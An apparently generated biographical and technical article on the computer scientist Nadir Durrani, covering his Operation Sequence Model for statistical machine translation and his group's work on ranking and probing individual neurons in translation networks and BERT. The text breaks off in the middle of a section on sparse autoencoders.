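# Nadir Durrani: from statistical machine translation to the study of neurons in language models

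## Education, posts and collaborators

Nadir Durrani is a computer scientist who works on machine translation and on interpreting neural networks that process language. He is a Senior Scientist in the Arabic Language Technologies group of the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) in Doha. His doctoral work at the University of Stuttgart produced the Operation Sequence Model, which treats translating a sentence as a series of steps. In 2017 he began studying, with colleagues in Doha and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), what neural networks learn about language when trained on a task such as translation, and where in the network that knowledge is encoded. Nearly all of this work has several authors, and the same few names recur.

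### Lahore to Edinburgh

Durrani studied computer science at the National University of Computer and Emerging Sciences in Pakistan. *Dr. Nadir Durrani*, a staff page at Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU), which QCRI is part of, dates the bachelor's degree to 2004 and the master's to 2007. For the master's thesis, in Lahore under Sarmad Hussain, Durrani worked on Urdu word segmentation, which means deciding where one word ends and the next begins. Spaces mark these boundaries in English, but an Urdu writer may leave out the space between two words when the last letter of the first would not join to the next letter anyway, and may put a space inside a word to keep two letters from joining. A program that splits Urdu text at the spaces therefore gets many words wrong, which leads to errors in any translation step that follows.

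During the same years Durrani worked for the PAN Localization project, which adapted desktops, browsers, word processors and fonts to Asian languages. Durrani's CV lists a post as research officer at the Center for Research in Urdu Language Processing in Lahore from 2005 to 2007 (the HBKU page gives the start as 2004) and another in 2005 as project coordinator at a government science agency in Vientiane, Laos.

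Durrani moved to Stuttgart in 2008 on a Pakistani scholarship and wrote a doctoral thesis there under Hinrich Schütze, Alexander Fraser and Helmut Schmid. In 2014 the German Society for Computational Linguistics named it the best dissertation in the field from 2011 to 2013, as the University of Stuttgart reported in *Nadir Durrani wins prize for best dissertation in Computational Linguistics* (2014).

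Durrani received the doctorate in 2012 and, that same year, interned at IBM's Watson Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, working on translation from Egyptian Arabic into English. Durrani then went to the University of Edinburgh as a postdoctoral researcher (2012–2014) under Philipp Koehn, who led the development of Moses, a then widely used open-source translation toolkit. The Operation Sequence Model became part of Moses. Durrani also worked on transliteration, rewriting words in another script, which helps a translation system handle names missing from its training data. The HBKU page lists awards from 2013 and 2014 for the best systems in several European languages at WMT, the field's yearly translation competition. Durrani competed both years as part of the Edinburgh team.

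### From statistical to neural translation

Durrani's translation systems from the Stuttgart and Edinburgh years were statistical. Building such a system starts with a large collection of sentences paired with their translations. A program works out which words correspond, then estimates translation probabilities largely by counting. If the German word *Bank* lines up with "bank" 700 times in 1,000 and with "bench" 300 times, the model gives the two translations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Phrase-based systems, the dominant kind in those years, also keep such counts for short strings of words. A second model, estimated from English text alone, scores how likely a string of English words is, and a third scores changes in word order. To translate a new sentence, the program searches for the English string with the best weighted combination of these scores. Long jumps in word order were a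 known weakness, especially in translation from German, where a verb may come at the end of its clause. According to the University of Stuttgart, Durrani's model was primarily meant to solve this problem.

To find out whether a change to a system helps, researchers translate a test set and compute BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches human reference translations. A program counts what share of the one-word sequences in the output also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. With those shares written as p₁ to p₄, the score is

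BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) when the output, of length c, is shorter than the reference, of length r. Without it, a system could score well by producing only a few words that were likely to be correct. If the reference is "the house is very small" and the output is "the house is very little", the shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, their product is 0.2, and the score is about 67. The score would be the same if the output had "purple" instead of "little", even though "little" is closer in meaning to "small". Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, and scores from different test sets are not comparable. Durrani later worked on using other evidence to judge quality. His entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Nadir Durrani*, includes a 2016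 paper on predicting the quality of a translation from the eye movements of people reading it.

Around 2016, neural machine translation displaced the statistical kind. A neural system is a single network, trained end to end on the same sort of paired sentences, with no separate tables of counts. MIT News' *Reading a neural network's mind* describes such a network as layers of simple processing units, each of which passes a number on to units in the layer above. Each connection has a weight that sets how much that number counts in the next calculation, and training repeatedly adjusts these weights. In a translation network, the first group of layers, the encoder, turns the source sentence into numbers, and a second group, the decoder, turns those numbers into a sentence in the target language.

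Neural translation systems are harder to inspect than the phrase-based systems they replaced. An engineer could check a phrase-based system by looking up its entry for *Bank* and reading the probabilities. An engineer can also print a neural network's weights, but there may be millions of them, and it is nearly impossible to work out from them what procedure the network follows.

Durrani and colleagues look instead at the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. At each layer, every word in a sentence has a list of numbers, called its representation. The list depends on the context, so "bank" has one representation beside "river" and another beside "loan". A neuron, in this line of work, is one position in the list. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, define it as the output of a single dimension from any component of a network,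 and note that other researchers call the same thing a feature, an expert or a unit. In the smaller standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, each layer's output has 768 neurons, so the twelve layers produce 9,216 numbers for each word. Running a large text through the model gives every neuron one value per word, and a researcher can then check whether a neuron's value tends to rise on, say, past-tense verbs or the names of cities.

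### Doha and the Arabic tools

Durrani joined QCRI as a Scientist in 2015 and became Senior Scientist in 2021, a title the HBKU staff page still listed in June 2026. HBKU's research portal lists him as lead principal investigator of a project on understanding, editing and optimising language models, which runs from July 2024 to June 2027. Kareem Darwish (2026), in *Open positions at QCRI*, dates the institute's founding to 2010. Durrani's homepage describes it as offering "a flavor of academic research and productization at the same time", and his own work has included both.

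The main products are three tools for Arabic. Farasa, which Durrani published in 2016 with Ahmed Abdelali, Darwish and Hamdy Mubarak, began as a segmenter. Arabic attaches conjunctions, prepositions and pronouns to the word beside them, so "and their book" is one written word, which Farasa splits into its parts. The task is related to the Urdu problem in Durrani's master's thesis. Shaheen (2015–2021) is a neural translation system between Arabic and English that also handles several dialects, which differ considerably from the standard written language. NatiQ (2018–2021) turns Arabic text into speech. It is harder to establish how much these systems are used. Sajjad wrote that the team's translation system, which he did not name, had translated 950 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by July 2020, and that Al Jazeera, the BBC and Deutsche Welle had used it. More recently, Durrani co-authored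 Fanar, QCRI's family of Arabic generative models, with many others.

### Co-authors

Hassan Sajjad is Durrani's longest-standing co-author. Both earned their doctorates at Stuttgart, and their first joint paper, published with Fraser and Schmid in 2010, used transliteration to translate Hindi into Urdu. This approach makes sense because the two languages share much of their vocabulary but write it in different scripts. Both had worked on statistical translation and on languages with little training data, and they moved into model interpretation together at QCRI. Sajjad has since left for Canada. According to NYU Abu Dhabi's *Hassan Sajjad*, he is now a full professor at Dalhousie University, where he directs the HyperMatrix research lab, and a visiting associate professor in Abu Dhabi.

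Fahim Dalvi came to QCRI in 2016 with a master's degree from Stanford and has been a software engineer there since 2017. According to HBKU's *Mr. Fahim Dalvi*, he is interested in turning research into practical applications, especially web applications. He is first author of the papers on NeuroX, the group's toolkit for ranking and inspecting neurons, and NxPlain, a later web tool for explaining a model's predictions. He also co-authored most of the interpretation papers, so his role goes well beyond programming.

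The connection to MIT was through Yonatan Belinkov, then a doctoral student of James Glass. Belinkov and Glass first published papers with Durrani in 2017. The joint team used the output of each layer of a trained translation network to train a second, smaller network on a task such as recognising parts of speech. If the second network does well, the layer's output must contain the information needed for the task. Belinkov and Glass applied the same technique to speech recognition without the QCRI group, and both lines of work fall within the subject of Belinkov's doctoral thesis, *On internal language representations in deep learning* (2018). After a postdoctoral post at Harvard, Belinkov moved to the Technion in Haifa. Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026) describes him as an associate professor there, on sabbatical at Harvard's Kempner Institute.

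As their careers diverged, Glass and Belinkov stopped co-authoring papers with Durrani after 2020, while Dalvi continued. Basel Mousi, a newer colleague, is first author of several of Durrani's papers from 2023 onward.

### Reasons for looking inside a network

In two texts from 2021, Durrani and co-authors explain why they think the work is worth doing. One is the survey of neuron research with Sajjad and Dalvi. The other is a tutorial, *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models*, on which the three worked with Narine Kokhlikyan of Facebook AI. In the tutorial, they cite trust, better information for decision makers and help with ethical decisions. In the survey, they argue that people hesitate to adopt systems they cannot see into where fairness, accountability and reliability matter as much as performance. Both texts support these claims with a single essay,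 Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), and neither introduction develops them much. Lipton himself complained that researchers use "interpretability" to mean several different things, which makes it hard to say how much trust any one method justifies.

The reasons for studying neurons in particular are more concrete. Researchers who know which neurons matter can delete the others to get a smaller model that takes less compute to run. They might also be able to reduce a model's bias if they know which neurons respond to gender or race. Belinkov gave an example of such bias in *Putting neural networks under the microscope*, an MIT News article about the joint work. English-to-Spanish systems often make "doctor" masculine and "nurse" feminine, whatever the sentence is about, because their training text follows that pattern. Belinkov suggested that if researchers can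 find the neurons that track gender, they may be able to correct the translation by intervening on them, though he called the method a work in progress.

A related motive is to find faults in the networks. In an early example from 2017, the team found that the decoder of a translation network was poor at distinguishing word forms such as tense and number. The team retrained the network to do this better, and its translations improved slightly.

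The tutorial acknowledges a gap between these aims and the most common methods. Studying representations can show that a network has information about gender, but this does not mean the network uses it when choosing between the masculine and feminine words for "doctor". Someone who wants to correct a bias or judge whether a particular decision was fair needs to know whether it does. The tutorial therefore devotes half of its title and an hour of its programme to causation analysis, which traces a prediction back to the input words and neurons that produced it.

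Sajjad and Belinkov now include safety among their research interests. Durrani's homepage and CV contain no statement on AI risk, alignment or regulation, and a web search for interviews and talks found none.

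## The Operation Sequence Model: translation as a series of steps

In *A Joint Sequence Translation Model with Integrated Reordering*, Durrani, Schmid and Fraser (2011) made up two German sentences to show a flaw in phrase-based translation, then the dominant method. In the first, "Er hat eine Pizza gegessen" ("He has eaten a pizza"), the verb is split, with "hat" near the start and "gegessen" at the end, while English puts "has" and "eaten" side by side. A phrase-based system gets the order right if its phrase table pairs the whole chunk "hat eine Pizza gegessen" with "has eaten a pizza". The second sentence replaces the pizza with "eine Menge Butterkekse" (a lot of butter cookies), so the chunk no longer matches, and the system may produce "he has a lot of butter cookies eaten".

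The fault arises because a phrase-based system scores each chunk independently of its neighbours. If "gegessen" is its own chunk, its translation score does not depend on the "hat" before it. The language model, which scores the English, may give the right order a higher score, but often not by enough. A separate reordering model records only whether a chunk tends to follow the previous one, swap places with it or go elsewhere. Most chunks occur only once in the training text, so even these estimates are poor. Phrase-based systems therefore usually ban jumps of more than about six words, which rules out many correct translations from German.

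A rival approach, N-gram-based translation, divides sentence pairs into the smallest units that translate each other, such as "hat" and "has", and predicts each unit from the few before it, so context carries over from one unit to the next. Its weakness is word order. The system rearranges the German sentence before translating it, using part-of-speech rules that cover at most seven words. It never tries an order that the rules do not produce, even when the English words would make that order obvious.

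Durrani's thesis took the small units and the running context from N-gram systems. It took from phrase-based systems the ability to learn which words trigger reordering, and to try different word orders during translation instead of beforehand. It also put reordering and word translation in a single sequence of steps, so that each kind of step could influence the other.

### The operations and their probabilities

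The model describes a process that writes the English sentence from left to right and puts each matching German word in its place as it goes. Durrani, Schmid and colleagues (2015), in *The Operation Sequence Model*, define eight operations. Five produce words:

- Generate (X, Y) adds a German unit X and its English translation Y. If X has several words, only the first appears at once and the rest wait in a queue.
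- Continue Source Cept adds the next German word from that queue. (A "cept" is a group of words that translates as one unit.)
- Generate Source Only (X) adds a German word that has no English counterpart, such as the particle "ja" in "Es ist ja nicht so schlimm" ("It is not that bad").
- Generate Target Only (Y) adds an English word that has no German counterpart.
- Generate Identical copies the same word into both sentences, which is useful for unknown names.

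The other three handle word order:

- Insert Gap leaves a space in the German sentence for words to come later.
- Jump Back (W) returns to an open gap and closes it. W says which gap, counting back from the rightmost German word so far.
- Jump Forward moves to the position just after the rightmost German word so far.

Once a program has matched the words in a training pair, a fixed procedure converts the pair into exactly one sequence of operations. In a phrase-based system, by contrast, the same translation can arise from several ways of cutting up the sentence, each with a different score. The probability of a German sentence F, an English sentence E and the alignment A between their words is

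p(F, E, A) = ∏ⱼ₌₁ᴶ p(oⱼ | oⱼ₋ₙ₊₁, …, oⱼ₋₁)

Here o₁ to o_J are the operations, and each one depends on the n − 1 before it. Standard language models of the time applied the same formula to words. The 2011 paper sets n to 9 and the 2015 article sets it to 5. When the training data contain no example of a history, the model falls back on a shorter one.

### A worked example

The pizza sentence takes seven operations:

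| Step | Operation | German so far | English so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate (er, he) | er | he |
| 2 | Generate (hat, has) | er hat | he has |
| 3 | Insert Gap | er hat ___ | he has |
| 4 | Generate (gegessen, eaten) | er hat ___ gegessen | he has eaten |
| 5 | Jump Back (1) | er hat ▸ gegessen | he has eaten |
| 6 | Generate (eine, a) | er hat eine gegessen | he has eaten a |
| 7 | Generate (Pizza, pizza) | er hat eine Pizza gegessen | he has eaten a pizza |

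The probability of the sentence pair is the product of seven numbers, one for each row. The third is p(Insert Gap | Generate (er, he), Generate (hat, has)). It should be high because the participle that goes with the auxiliary "hat" usually comes at the end of the clause, so the training data will contain many gaps at this point. With n = 5, the last number depends on steps 3 to 6, so the probability of "pizza" depends on the verb "eaten", even though "gegessen" comes after "Pizza" in the German. If the sentence continued after "gegessen", the next operation would be Jump Forward.

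For the butter cookies, steps 1 to 6 stay the same and only the end changes, to Generate (Menge, lot of) and Generate (Butterkekse, butter cookies). Steps 1 to 5 would work for anything that someone has eaten, however many words go into the gap. In one test sentence from the 2011 paper, the system moved "vote" across about 20 English words to its correct place after "would".

The patterns the model learns are still tied to particular words. In an example from the 2015 article, learning to translate "sie würden … stimmen" ("they would vote") does not help the model translate "er würde … wählen" ("he would vote"), because both the pronoun and the verb are different. Durrani and colleagues found that the model was using only two preceding operations on average, since longer histories were too rare in the training data. They added a second version of the model that used parts of speech in place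 of words. Its average history was about one and a half operations longer, and it raised BLEU by a further 0.26 points on average for translation between German and English.

Because of the left-to-right rule, the model cannot split an English unit such as "poured … down" in "poured the drink down", although it can split a German one. The early versions dealt with this by deleting the link to the more common word, "down", from the training data.

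### Choosing a translation

Like other statistical systems, this one searches for the translation with the highest weighted sum of scores:

Ê = argmax_E Σⱼ λⱼ hⱼ(F, E)

Each h is a score, or feature, and each λ is a weight that a tuning program sets using a separate set of sentences. The operation model supplies one feature and the English language model another. In the 2011 paper, a third feature corrects for double counting, because the operation model already includes an estimate of how likely the English is. Eight more features measure such things as the length of the output, the number of German words left untranslated, and the number of gaps and how long they stay open. The gap features discourage reordering, because human translators change the word order for reasons that a program often cannot infer from the source sentence. Without these additions, the plain probability model scored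 about 3 BLEU points below the best version.

### Tests against other systems

Durrani and colleagues first compared the model with Moses in 2011, training on 200,000 sentence pairs and testing on about 1,000 news sentences. From German to English, the version with no limit on jumps scored 18.97, against 18.57 for Moses with its usual six-word limit. From Spanish it scored 22.17 against 21.67. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference from French (20.94 against 20.84) was not. Without the limit, Moses's German score fell to 17.41, so the new model was much better at distinguishing good long jumps from bad ones.

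But the small units made the search harder. To translate "Wie heißen Sie" as "What is your name", the system has to pair "Wie" with "What is", "heißen" with "name" and "Sie" with "your". *Model With Minimal Translation Units, But Decode With Phrases* (Durrani, Fraser and Schmid, 2013) reports that these English translations ranked 124th, 56th and 9th among the options for their German units. A system normally considers only about the best 20, so it would never try the first two. A phrase-based system can store the whole question after seeing it once.

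They solved this by keeping the operation model for scoring but letting the search program use whole phrases. They measured how often each version of the search found the best-scoring translation that any version had found. From German, this share rose from about 42% to 80%, and BLEU rose from 20.14 to 20.83. From French, the share rose from 55% to 93%, and BLEU from 21.87 to 22.17. They gave the phrase version a smaller pool of candidates so that both took about the same time. The new system beat Moses on all nine test sets from German, French and Spanish, by 0.34 to 1.12 BLEU points. It was allowed longer jumps than Moses, but raising Moses's limit to match made its German results worse.

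The 2015 article repeated the comparison with about two million sentence pairs and four test sets per language. With phrases in the search, the system scored higher than Moses by 1.00 to 1.36 points when translating from German, 0.23 to 0.83 from French and 0.24 to 0.82 from Spanish. Ten of the twelve differences were significant. With small units alone, the Spanish system had been no better than Moses overall, so its improvement depended on using phrases in the search.

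### Inside Moses

Few research groups would give up an established toolkit for a new one, so it mattered whether the model could improve Moses itself. Durrani, Hoang and colleagues (2013), in *Can Markov Models Over Minimal Translation Units Help Phrase-Based SMT?*, added it as an extra feature and tested eight language pairs:

| Language pair | Moses | Moses with the operation model |
|---|---|---|
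| French to English | 31.89 | 32.13 |
| Spanish to English | 35.07 | 35.65 |
| Czech to English | 23.88 | 24.23 |
| Russian to English | 33.45 | 33.91 |
| English to French | 29.89 | 30.54 |
| English to Spanish | 35.03 | 35.49 |
| English to Czech | 16.22 | 16.62 |
| English to Russian | 23.88 | 24.25 |

Seven of the eight gains were significant. They were modest, but Moses already had its own reordering model, and the same addition helped in every language pair. An earlier attempt had lowered the Russian-to-English score because it altered the training alignments to remove English words with no counterpart. The Generate Target Only operation made those alterations unnecessary. The Edinburgh team used the model in its entries to the 2013 WMT competition.

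To check whether some of the gain came from the extra context rather than the treatment of word order, the 2015 article tested the model inside Moses without its reordering operations. The average gain over six language pairs fell from 0.46 points to 0.13, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the reordering. From English to German, even the full model's gains were not significant. The model also slowed translation. Translating a test set into English took Moses 93 minutes on average without the model and 131 minutes with it.

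### The change to neural translation

For the 2016 IWSLT, an evaluation campaign for spoken-language translation, QCRI built both a phrase-based system and a fully neural one. The phrase-based system was about as strong as the team could make it. *QCRI Machine Translation Systems for IWSLT 16* (Durrani, Dalvi and colleagues, 2017) reports that it included the Operation Sequence Model, a very large language model and a neural network that helped to score translations. The fully neural system still beat it by 2 BLEU points from Arabic to English, more than the operation model had gained over Moses in any of the tests above, and by a smaller margin from English to Arabic.

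The winning system combined the predictions of eight networks, which generally improves results, so a single network would probably have won by a smaller margin. But Dalvi, Zhang and colleagues also reported in *QCRI Live Speech Translation System* that, in the team's working product, the neural system translated significantly better than the phrase-based one, though it was slower.

In 2017 Durrani and Dalvi tried to apply the idea to neural models. They first used a small neural network to estimate the probabilities of the operations inside a phrase-based system. Together with a neural version of the older reordering model, this raised BLEU by up to 0.6 points from German to English and 0.5 in the other direction. They then inserted reordering operations into the training text of a fully neural system. Such systems normally handle long-distance reordering through attention, a mechanism that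 sets how much each source word counts towards the next output word. They tried both coarse and detailed operations, but neither improved on the ordinary neural system. The BLEU scores don't show whether attention was already handling the reordering or the extra symbols were a poor way to supply the information.

Engineers could inspect the operation model, as they could a phrase-based system's table. To find out why "eaten" came straight after "has", they could print the operations, find the gap and the jump, and look up the probability of each. A neural system may produce the same English sentence without any step that corresponds to Insert Gap. Its attention weights show which German words counted most towards "eaten", but they contain no explicit rule about participles. Researchers need experiments to find out whether the network represents "gegessen" as a participle, and in which layer.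 The 2017 work with MIT began with questions of this kind about word structure.

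## Finding the neurons that carry linguistic information

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues studied what translation networks learn about word structure. They trained translation systems on transcripts of TED talks, froze the weights, and recorded the representation of each word at each layer. They then trained a second network, known as a probing classifier, to predict each word's part of speech from these representations.

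The encoders had two layers of 500 neurons each. These are the classifier's accuracies, in per cent, for systems translating into English:

| Source language | Before the encoder | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| French | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Czech | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |

Before the encoder, a word is represented by the same numbers in every sentence, so the improvement at layer 1 probably comes from context. Layer 2 was slightly worse, even though adding it improved translation (by 1.11 BLEU points from Arabic to Hebrew). Belinkov and colleagues suggest that lower layers deal more with word structure and higher layers with meaning. But they didn't test meaning, and the differences between layers are small. In a Czech system that built its word representations from letters, layer 2 did better than layer 1.

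Using letters made a much bigger difference than the choice of layer. In Arabic-to-English translation, it raised the classifier's accuracy from 80.3% to 93.7% on text with hand-checked labels, and BLEU from 24.7 to 28.4. Arabic attaches "the" to the front of a noun and often marks plurals with an ending, so letters help most with words the system has never seen.

When the team trained systems to translate the same Arabic sentences into different languages, the one translating into English had the best Arabic representations. This was surprising because Hebrew and German have richer word structure than English, so translating into them might seem to require more knowledge of Arabic word structure. A system that merely copied Arabic had very high BLEU scores but worse representations, so a high BLEU score doesn't guarantee good information about word structure.

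### Linguistic Correlation Analysis

The accuracy for a whole layer gives no indication of whether the information is in five neurons or five hundred. To find out, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, introduced Linguistic Correlation Analysis. It uses a linear probing classifier, which multiplies each neuron's value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. Training minimises

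L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P_θ(lᵢ | xᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the classifier gives a high probability to the correct label lᵢ of each word xᵢ. The L1 penalty, ‖θ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and pushes the weights of unhelpful neurons to zero. On its own, it might keep one neuron from a group that all carry the same information and discard the rest. The L2 penalty, ‖θ‖₂², is the sum of the squared weights and tends to spread the weight across such a group. The two λs set the strength of the penalties.

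After training, a program ranks the neurons for each label by absolute weight. Here is an invented example with four neurons and the label "verb":

| Neuron (invented) | Weight | Value on "walked" | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| B | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.03 |

B ranks highest, then C, with A and D tied. B's weight is negative because its value tends to drop for verbs, which is as informative as a rise. The last column adds up to 1.22. If the score for "not a verb" is 0, this gives "verb" a probability of 0.77. We can check the ranking by ablation. Setting A and D to zero lowers the score only to 1.20, and the probability still rounds to 0.77. Setting B and C to zero instead lowers the score to 0.02 and the probability to about 0.5, which is close to chance.

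In the experiment on English parts of speech, the classifier scored 93.5% with all the neurons of a translation encoder. It scored 69.8% when the team kept only the highest-ranked tenth and set the rest to zero, and 15.8% with only the lowest-ranked tenth, so the ranking reflects what this classifier relies on. But new classifiers trained on the top or bottom tenth alone scored 89.1% and 80.6%, so even the lowest-ranked neurons contain a good deal of information. A baseline that gave each known word its most frequent tag scored 91.6%, only 1.9 points below the classifier with every neuron.

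A neuron's weight also depends on the scale of its values, since a neuron with large values needs only a small weight to have the same effect. The spread of values varies greatly between layers, so Sajjad and colleagues recommend putting all neurons on a common scale first.

Some of the top neurons were easy to interpret. One had its strongest values on the names of months, and another on words such as "no", "nothing" and "neither". Months needed only a couple of neurons, while nouns and verbs involved several dozen. *NeuroX* (2018) describes the group's toolkit, which can rank neurons either for a labelled property or by comparing several networks.

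### Changing a translation through its neurons

The comparison between networks, called cross-model correlation, needs no labels. It assumes that if separately trained networks develop similar neurons, those neurons probably matter for the task. A program records every neuron's values over the same text and gives each neuron its highest correlation with any neuron in another network:

score(i) = max |ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ)|, over all neurons j in the other networks

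In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, including Durrani, applied this to 18 networks. In an English-to-Spanish network, setting the top 50 of the 500 neurons in the encoder's upper layer to zero lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while doing the same to the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. Because the neurons were ablated in the translation network rather than in a classifier, the result shows that the translations depend on them. However, many of them track a word's position in the sentence rather than its grammar. Dalvi and colleagues also found that ablating the top neurons for parts of speech damaged translation less than ablating the top cross-model neurons.

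Bau and colleagues then tried to control the output. They looked for the encoder neuron that best predicted whether the Spanish verb would be in the past or the present. Before the decoder ran, they set that neuron to

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is its average value for the original tense and μ₂ its average for the desired one. At β = −1 the neuron takes the desired tense's average, and lower values of β push it further. In one example, "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", the Spanish verb changed from "apoyó" (supported) to "apoya" (supports).

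Changing one neuron switched the tense from past to present in 67% of cases and from present to past in 49%. At the best setting, this lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. Changing five neurons succeeded in only 37% of cases for number and 21% for gender. The result for gender was the weakest, even though gender bias was the paper's main example of why such control would be useful.

### Neurons in pretrained language models

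In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues applied Linguistic Correlation Analysis to BERT and three other models trained on general text. They trained one classifier on all layers together, then looked for the smallest set of top neurons that came within about half a percentage point of its accuracy. They counted 9,984 neurons in BERT, including the input layer.

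| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total neurons | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Parts of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Meaning categories, such as location | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| Detailed syntactic roles | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

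Syntax took more neurons than parts of speech in every model. The neurons for syntax were mostly in higher layers, although BERT's were more spread out than the other models'.

A classifier might reach high accuracy by memorising which label goes with which word. To check, Durrani and colleagues gave each word a random label and trained classifiers to predict those labels. If a classifier isn't just memorising, its accuracy should be much higher on the real labels than on the random ones. For parts of speech in BERT, the gap was 14 points with all neurons and 32 with the selected 400, so the smaller set did better on this test. Ranking the neurons was less useful for syntactic roles. When they kept only the top fifth of BERT's neurons, accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 71.1% for a random fifth.

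Many neurons also duplicate one another. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) grouped neurons with strongly correlated values, using 1 − |correlation| as the distance between two neurons. They then trained classifiers on one randomly chosen neuron from each group. They could discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without lowering average accuracy across the tasks. When they also stopped at a lower layer and ranked the remaining neurons, they kept 97% of performance with at most 10% of the neurons. Ten BERT neurons were enough to maintain that level when judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

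The classifier can ignore 85% of BERT's neurons, but BERT still has to compute many of them to produce the ones the classifier needs. Durrani and colleagues point out that zeroing neurons in a lower layer alters the useful ones above it. Extracting representations from BERT became 2.8 times faster for word-level tasks, because the program could stop at an early layer. For sentence-level tasks, which need most of the layers, it became only 1.1 times faster.

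*How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) examined what happens to this knowledge when a pretrained model is adapted to a new task. The models in these studies are all small and old by the standards of 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The BERT version has 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), while Google's T5 already had 11 billion when the redundancy study came out.

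### Information the network has and information it uses

Belinkov co-wrote all the experimental studies above, except possibly the last, and then criticized how they evaluated rankings. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) object that the usual test does not separate the quality of a ranking from the quality of the classifier. Researchers train a classifier on the top-ranked neurons and treat its accuracy as a measure of the ranking, but a good classifier can do well even with poorly chosen neurons.

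They tested this on a multilingual BERT by pairing two types of classifier with several neuron rankings, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of these, good rankings beat random ones, which beat reversed ones, with either classifier. In the rest, one classifier using a random or even reversed ranking could beat the other using its best ranking. The classifier that assumes neuron values follow a bell curve was partly memorising the labels of particular words.

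Their alternative, Probeless, ranks neurons without a classifier. It averages the representations of, say, all singular words and all plural words, and orders neurons by the absolute difference between the two averages. When a property has more than two values, it adds up the differences for every pair of values.

Antverg and Belinkov also object that a neuron may contain information that the network never uses. To test this, they changed neurons' values and looked at the words the model then predicted. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without affecting the output. They had more success shifting the values towards the average for another label, with larger shifts for higher-ranked neurons. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons chosen by Probeless produced the right word in the other gender in 37% of predictions, while zeroing the same 50 never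 did. Zeroing a neuron can therefore have no effect even when the network uses it, so an ablation with no effect is weak evidence that a neuron is unimportant.

Linguistic Correlation Analysis did reasonably well on this test. Its neurons gave 29% for the same Spanish property. For English tense, it did slightly better than Probeless in all three layers tested, but needed about twice as many neurons. So it finds neurons that the model uses, but a neuron's high rank alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

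### Comparing methods by vote

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, with Durrani among them, accepted the objection to judging rankings by classifier accuracy. They gave an example of their own: on parts of speech in BERT, a classifier with 100 randomly chosen neurons reached 92%, against 95% to 98% with neurons from the ranking methods. No one has a list of the correct neurons to compare against, so they proposed letting the methods vote. The overlap between two methods' sets of top neurons, S₁ and S₂, is

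o = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

and a method's score is its average overlap with all the others. A second score gives more weight to neurons near the top of the lists. On that score, for parts of speech in BERT, Probeless came first with 0.53 and Linguistic Correlation Analysis second with 0.51. The bell-curve method had 0.17 and a random selection 0.02. Probeless also led in nearly every layer and model they tested.

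The abstract's claim that ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons is true only for some pairs of methods. Linguistic Correlation Analysis shared up to 66% with Probeless and 64% with a classifier that uses only the L1 penalty. A classifier with only the L2 penalty shared at most 29% with any other method.

Agreement is good evidence only if the methods don't share the same faults. Three of the six methods are the same linear classifier with different penalties, so their votes are far from independent. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby", and that a method which found a different but equally valid set of neurons would get a low score. Agreement with Probeless is stronger evidence, because Probeless trains no classifier. If it selects the same top neurons, they are unlikely to be just an accident of how the classifier was trained. But both methods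 look for neurons whose values differ between two groups of words, and would select such a neuron even if the network didn't use it, so voting can't show whether the network uses the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov's interventions give better evidence for Probeless, which usually did best in them on multilingual BERT.

### Neurons or learned features

All these methods treat the neuron as the natural unit to study. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the common objection that a single neuron is a poor unit because it often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping the features. Fan and colleagues recognise the problem too. They write that none of the methods they compared explicitly looks for neurons with several functions, and that Probeless can't find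 them.

The main alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns new units from the first one's representations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard form:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(φ(x) − b_d) + b_e)ᵢ

φ̂(x) = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

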